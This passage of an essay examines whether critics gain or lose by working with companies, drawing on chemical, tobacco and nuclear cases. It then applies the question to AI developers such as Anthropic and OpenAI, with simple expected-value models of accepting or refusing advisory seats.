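Reports and codes of conduct are full of statements that companies don't yet live up to. In 2013 Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued that such "aspirational talk" can still be useful. A company that describes itself as better than it is gives its staff a goal and its critics a standard to quote back at it. If critics punish every gap between words and conduct as hypocrisy, companies may stop promising anything they are not already doing.

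A year earlier, Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert had described something similar, which they called "creeping commitment", among banks that signed the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for the social and environmental risks of large projects such as dams. A bank might sign for the sake of its reputation and then find itself trapped, because campaigners and its own employees began to expect it to follow the principles.

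Responsible Care is a difficulty for this argument, since its members made many promises but cut their pollution no faster than companies outside the programme. But its promises were too vague for anyone to catch a company breaking them. A company can claim to have kept a promise to keep reducing waste after almost any result. Axon's promise not to put face matching on police cameras was specific enough for people to notice that the trial in Edmonton conflicted with it. Aspirational talk therefore seems most likely to help when it is specific and when people outside the company can find out what happened.

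### What happens to the critics

Dorothea Baur and Hans Peter Schmitz argued in 2012 that pressure on charities and campaign groups to be accountable can make companies more likely to co-opt them. Donors and watchdogs want a group to show efficient spending and visible results, and a company that partners with the group wants help showing that the company is responsible. A group that tries to satisfy both will prefer projects with quick, measurable results to a long argument about the company's main business. Baur and Schmitz wanted groups to answer more to the people they claim to speak for, even if this made partnerships more tense.

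Jon Burchell and Joanne Cook (2013) looked for two kinds of co-optation: companies taking over campaigners' language, and companies drawing campaigners into taking part. They found pressure of both kinds, but thought "co-optation" was too simple a word for the result. Campaigners could also use the language of responsibility against companies that had adopted it, and could talk to a company without giving up confrontation.

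The political scientist Markus Holdo argued more generally in 2019 that researchers are too quick to claim co-optation. When protesters accept a seat and the protests die down, the authorities may have absorbed them, but the protesters may also have got some of what they wanted. Holdo added that those in power sometimes have good reason to leave their critics independent, because critics they visibly control can't give them much legitimacy. That reasoning has limits, since Philip Morris's documents show that the company wanted its partners to look independent but needed only a few of them, and hoped to use their credibility against everyone else.

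### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things, which explains a good deal of the disagreement.

| Case | What researchers measured | What stood behind the arrangement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1987–2001 | Toxic emissions | Self-assessment, with no penalties in practice | Members improved no faster than other companies |
| American nuclear operators' safety institute | Risk of accidents | A regulator that could close a plant | Large improvement, in the judgment of one close observer |
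| Dow's project with an environmental group | Toxic emissions | Savings for the company | A cut of 37% |
| 300 large firms, 1993–2009 | Answers to shareholder proposals | Boycotts and shareholder campaigns | Firms with new reports or committees became more receptive than similar firms |
| Project Sunrise, from 1995 | Internal plans and public opinion | Lawsuits and the threat of regulation | A better reputation and a partly completed plan to divide critics |

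McDonnell and colleagues studied how companies responded to requests, while King and Lenox studied how much companies polluted, so both findings can be true of the same company. For example, a chemical manufacturer could settle every shareholder proposal it received, publish a longer report each year and release as much benzene as before. The more receptive firms did not get better ratings, which fits this explanation, although such ratings are a crude measure of conduct.

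Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no sign that membership in the American programme reduced pollution, even with eleven or twelve years of data after it began. This suggests that a lack of time to change explains less than one might expect. Changes in procedure probably do come before changes in conduct, however, and King and Lenox had only about six years of data.

Penalties seem to matter more. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. A government regulator also backed it. The institute twice disclosed its findings to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition, so penalties may not be the whole explanation. But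 Gujarat's pollution auditors also worked in a system where a regulator could act on their findings.

The companies that changed were all under outside pressure, except Dow, whose project paid for itself. Many companies let critics in hoping to escape that pressure. The firms that McDonnell and colleagues studied adopted their committees under pressure, and activists kept pressing them afterwards. Responsible Care may have reduced the pressure on its members, which would help explain why companies outside the programme improved more.

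### Where the comparison with AI is weak

King and Lenox could expose the chemical industry's failings because the law required its factories to report how much of each chemical they released. They remarked that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is probably one of them. AI has no agreed unit of harm comparable to a pound of arsenic. Researchers would also struggle to find a comparison group, because nearly all the leading developers consult outside critics in some way, and there are only a handful of them, compared with about 1,500 chemical companies.

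The firms in the 2015 study were large and established before 1990, and anyone who held $2,000 of their shares could challenge them. Critics can't do this at a developer with no publicly traded shares. The effects the study found also took years to develop, and an AI developer may release several models before a new board committee learns its job.

Tobacco is the least suitable comparison, though critics of AI companies often use it. Cigarettes kill many of the people who use them as intended, and Philip Morris's opponents wanted people to stop smoking. Many critics of AI developers use AI, some help to build it, and they disagree about which of its dangers are real. A developer and a critic can therefore share a goal, such as a model that refuses to help make a weapon, more easily than a cigarette company and a cancer charity can. AI critics also do work that companies need. A good red-teamer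 may find a fault that the developer's staff missed, whereas a resident on a chemical plant's advisory panel could rarely have repaired the plant.

There is also more evidence about Philip Morris's motives than about those of AI developers. Courts made Philip Morris's internal files public, but nobody has seen a comparable set from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. It would be unfair to assume that AI developers have a plan like Philip Morris's Project Sunrise, but the lack of documents doesn't prove that they don't. In the 1990s, the public record would have shown Philip Morris offering to help keep cigarettes away from children, but not what it was planning internally.

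## Should a critic accept the invitation?

Critics have to decide whether to accept an invitation before they know what it will lead to. Axon's advisers had up to four years of access and won some real changes before most resigned, while Google's council never gave any advice. People who worry about the same dangers can reach opposite decisions, often because they disagree about who would take the seat if they turned it down.

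### The case for joining

In late 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, where he had studied the risks of AI for nearly seven years. He joined Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, put the chance of AI "destroying the entire future of the human species" in double digits, and said no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He took the job because he thought it might be where he could do the most to help the arrival of advanced AI go well.

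Carlsmith's main argument is that leading developers can do some useful things better than anyone else. They can test safety methods on the most advanced models, publish credible evidence of danger and support regulation that their rivals oppose. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that their benefits outweighed the harm it did by intensifying the race to build AI. But he was wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic making a sacrifice that would cripple its business.

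Carlsmith also argued that a person can do good inside a harmful company. Most employees strengthen whatever their employer is doing, but a particular job may counteract it. He knew people working on safety at companies he trusted less than Anthropic, and he thought they were right to be there.

Access is another reason to join. Carlsmith had written about AI developers from a distance for years and wanted to see the pressures they face up close. An insider may also learn of a problem before the public does and leave a written record of their objection. The people who build models may take a danger more seriously if they eat lunch with someone who worries about it. If everyone with such worries refuses to join, the developer can still hire someone less worried.

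Carlsmith accepted shares in Anthropic, at least for now, partly to give money away and partly for his and his family's security. One reader objected that nobody who helps judge whether Claude is safe should stand to lose money if it is judged unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that shares affected his thinking much less than his friends, his status and the pleasure of being in the know did. That matches Kwak's account of how regulators come to agree with bankers, but it is hardly reassuring, because it is easier for a critic to refuse shares than friendships.

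### The case for refusing

Some scholars think critics can strengthen the AI industry even while attacking it. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes five "decoys" that absorb critics' attention: arguments about what AI is, whether it is inevitable, what it will disrupt, whether it is safe and how to regulate it. It argues that while critics debate these subjects, a small group of companies and investors gains control of the money, chips, data centres and labour that AI depends on.

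The paper applies this argument to projects that invite affected communities to help design AI systems. Such projects treat the systems as inevitable and give participants no say over who pays for AI or profits from it. "Such work therefore feeds rather than resists the Project of AI," Vertesi and colleagues write. On this reasoning, even an honest and skilled critic can feed the Project of AI, because a red-teamer who finds a serious fault makes the product easier to sell.

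The argument rests on social theory and the history of other markets. Vertesi and colleagues do not measure whether critics' participation attracted investment or weakened a law. So many activities could count as decoys that the claim is hard to test. Nor is it a clear reason to refuse an invitation, because a critic who campaigns about chatbot safety from outside would be following a decoy too. Vertesi and colleagues advise critics to change the subject, for example by campaigning for stronger antitrust enforcement and higher taxes on capital gains.

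Some people who share Carlsmith's fears make a narrower objection. They argue that safety researchers help a developer recruit other idealistic people, resist stricter laws and use a reputation for care to sell products. Some safety jobs may be largely for show, because the research cannot keep up with the pace of development. If a developer had no safety researchers, its recklessness would at least be visible. The objection is weaker if insiders are willing to expose dangerous practices, which outsiders often can't do.

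Carlsmith shared the concern that his move would make people trust Anthropic too much, and he published his disagreements with the company partly to prevent this. For example, he thought he might have pushed harder than Anthropic for regulation. But many more people will hear that someone well known for worrying about AI joined Anthropic than will read his explanation, which is thousands of words long.

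Luke Stark, who studies the ethics of AI at Western University in Canada, turned down a $60,000 research grant from Google in March 2021 because of its treatment of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the former leaders of its ethical AI team. Google had forced Gebru out in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, and had later dismissed Mitchell. Two roboticists, Hadas Kress-Gazit and Scott Niekum, withdrew from a Google workshop at about the same time. Google did not reinstate Gebru or Mitchell, and it could give the money to other researchers. But the refusals kept Google from associating itself with the three academics, and gave the press another reason to report the dismissals.

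### What happens to an empty seat?

A critic might join a panel that she wishes did not exist because a milder critic would otherwise take the seat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a demanding critic has a 10% chance of winning a change that benefits the public by 100 units, but her presence lends the company undeserved trust, which harms the public by 15 units. A milder critic would lend the same trust but have only a 4% chance of winning the change. Compared with having no panel, the public would lose 5 units on average if the demanding critic joined and 11 if the milder one did.

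| Who takes the seat | Expected value of the change | Cost of undeserved trust | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demanding critic | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| A milder critic | 4 | 15 | −11 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Joining is 6 units better than being replaced and 5 units worse than leaving the seat empty. The demanding critic should therefore join if the chance that the company finds a replacement is above 5/11, or about 45%.

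Refusal is much harder to justify when the company has many other critics to ask. Suppose it can ask five milder critics, each with an independent 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is only 33%, so the demanding critic should join. She should stay out only if each of the five is at least 89% likely to refuse.

A milder critic who believed these numbers would also prefer an empty seat, since joining would change the result from 0 to −11. But he might accept because he overrates his own chances, or because he expects someone even milder to be invited next. Refusal is therefore a coordination problem, since every candidate may want the seat to stay empty but has a reason to take it unless he can trust the others to refuse.

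Critics can build that trust by publicly agreeing beforehand to decline. Much of the public health world agreed not to work with tobacco companies, with support from an international treaty. AI critics have no comparable agreement. When Axon invited civil liberties and racial justice groups to join its board, most declined, and the company found other members.

Carlsmith describes a similar difficulty in the race between developers. A rule that everyone should stop gives Anthropic little reason to stop alone if some rivals would continue regardless. A pledge among critics would likewise achieve little if those most willing to accept an invitation did not sign it.

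The result would reverse, making joining better than an empty seat, if the demanding critic had more than a 15% chance of success or if the undeserved trust did less than 10 units of harm. Fame, by contrast, favors refusing. A little-known replacement might lend only 8 units of trust, for a net result of −4, and the famous critic should then refuse even if she is certain to be replaced.

A real critic would have to guess all these quantities. She might also overestimate her chance of success, because a high estimate would justify accepting a flattering invitation.

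### Joining with a credible exit

The economist Albert Hirschman gave social scientists the terms "exit" (leaving an organisation) and "voice" (complaining to it) in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and argued that each affects the other. If leaving is too easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. But managers have little reason to listen to people they know will never leave. Voice therefore works best when exit is possible but not too attractive, and loyalty can help by making people more likely to complain before they leave.

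Drawing on an account by James Thomson, a former official, Hirschman gave the example of American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in Lyndon Johnson's government. Their colleagues gave them a recognised role as in-house dissenters, which let the dissenters feel they had done their duty and their colleagues feel they had heard both sides. The dissenters' arguments lost much of their force because colleagues could predict them and did not expect the dissenters to resign.

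Hirschman also explained why such people may stay too long. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it, whereas someone who dislikes a car can buy another. An AI critic who leaves a developer will likewise live with whatever the developer builds, so she may feel that the company needs her more as its conduct gets worse.

A credible threat to leave can make joining worthwhile even if it does not make the critic more persuasive. Suppose the demanding critic promises to resign publicly if she doesn't win her change, and that her resignation would undo 10 of the 15 units of undeserved trust. She has a 10% chance of winning and staying, which leaves all 15 units in place, and a 90% chance of leaving, which leaves 5. The expected amount of undeserved trust falls from 15 units to 6, so the net result of joining rises from −5 to 4. If few people noticed her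 resignation and it undid only 5 units, the net result would be −0.5.

Carlsmith negotiated some terms before he joined. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his own work there, but he can write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He said he would have a strong reason to leave if he could not write as much as he wanted, and he planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to go. But he would receive his shares only if he stayed long enough, which gives him a financial reason to stay.

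Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, left in September 2026 after three years. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to do so. This made it harder to dismiss his warning as self-interested. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says 100 million people saw the posts in which he explained his decision. His exit prompted Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, to reply publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

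A few days later, Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown and for evaluators inside every leading developer. Legum (2026) wrote in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* that the essay "appeared partly inspired" by Coxon, but called its proposals relatively toothless and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development. Amodei had probably been considering such proposals for longer than a few days, so Coxon may have affected the essay's timing more than its content. An outside adviser who resigned would usually have less to give up than Coxon and would probably reach far fewer people.

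### Calling Anthropic unsafe

Critics who stay outside can try to take legitimacy away from a developer. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". It declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

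*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The centre also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills and of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause when it revised its safety policy in February. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November.

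The signatories include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants to speed up AI development, and leaders of groups that want to pause it. This coalition is hard to dismiss as one faction, but its members would struggle to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. They ask people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power" but demand no particular decision, so it will be hard to tell whether their statement had any influence. Anthropic's share offering went ahead the next day and raised more than $81 billion, the most in history.

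Campaigners who had always opposed Anthropic told the public little by opposing it again. Thomas Wolf's signature is more informative, because he co-founded Hugging Face, which had recently been in early talks to evaluate Anthropic's models. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, also signed. The institute's 2026 safety index had ranked Anthropic first among nine developers, but with a grade of only C+, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The ranking and the signatures are consistent, because the best company in a poor group can still be unsafe. The signatures also make it harder for Anthropic to present the ranking as the institute's approval.

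Some people behind the statement have had ties to Anthropic's rivals. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, became a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI in 2023, for a symbolic one-dollar salary and no shares. The statement's website gives only his position at the centre, though it discloses that another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI and now runs River AI. These ties don't make the charges false, and the statement says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. But readers would want to know about the ties for the same reason they would want to know who paid for an evaluator's report.

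The Center for AI Safety said in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined" a coalition in signing the statement, but six days later it said in its newsletter that it had led the effort. The statement's website gave the centre's email address, so the centre's involvement was much easier to discover than OpenAI's role in the California coalition for children's safety.

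Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is the prospect that someone else will build it. He also agrees with many of the company's opponents that no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building it safely. He disagrees with them mainly about whether a worried person can do more from inside the company.

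### The cost of staying outside

Critics who refuse to work with a developer keep their independence, but opposing it can bring legal costs. In 2025 Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing to stop the company from restructuring its business. OpenAI used the case to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News.

A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, at his home during dinner. Calvin said it demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then campaigning for SB 53, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, also received demands for information about his group's funding and contacts. He later said insurers had refused to cover the group because of the subpoena.

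OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had involved itself in the lawsuit by filing a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

The question was reasonable because a competitor was suing OpenAI, and one of the recipients, the Future of Life Institute, had received $10 million from Musk in 2015. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill to answer it. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged he might be risking his career by saying so.

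Burdens like these can make an invitation more attractive than it should be. If refusing left the demanding critic in the earlier example 6 units worse off, through legal bills and worry, she would prefer joining, at −5, even if the seat would otherwise stay empty. The public would still be better off if she refused. There is no evidence that OpenAI offered any of the nonprofits a seat as an alternative, or that the subpoenas silenced them. Encode opposed OpenAI's ballot measure in February 2026, after Common Sense had broken with other child-safety groups to support it. Johnston signed the statement against Anthropic in November.
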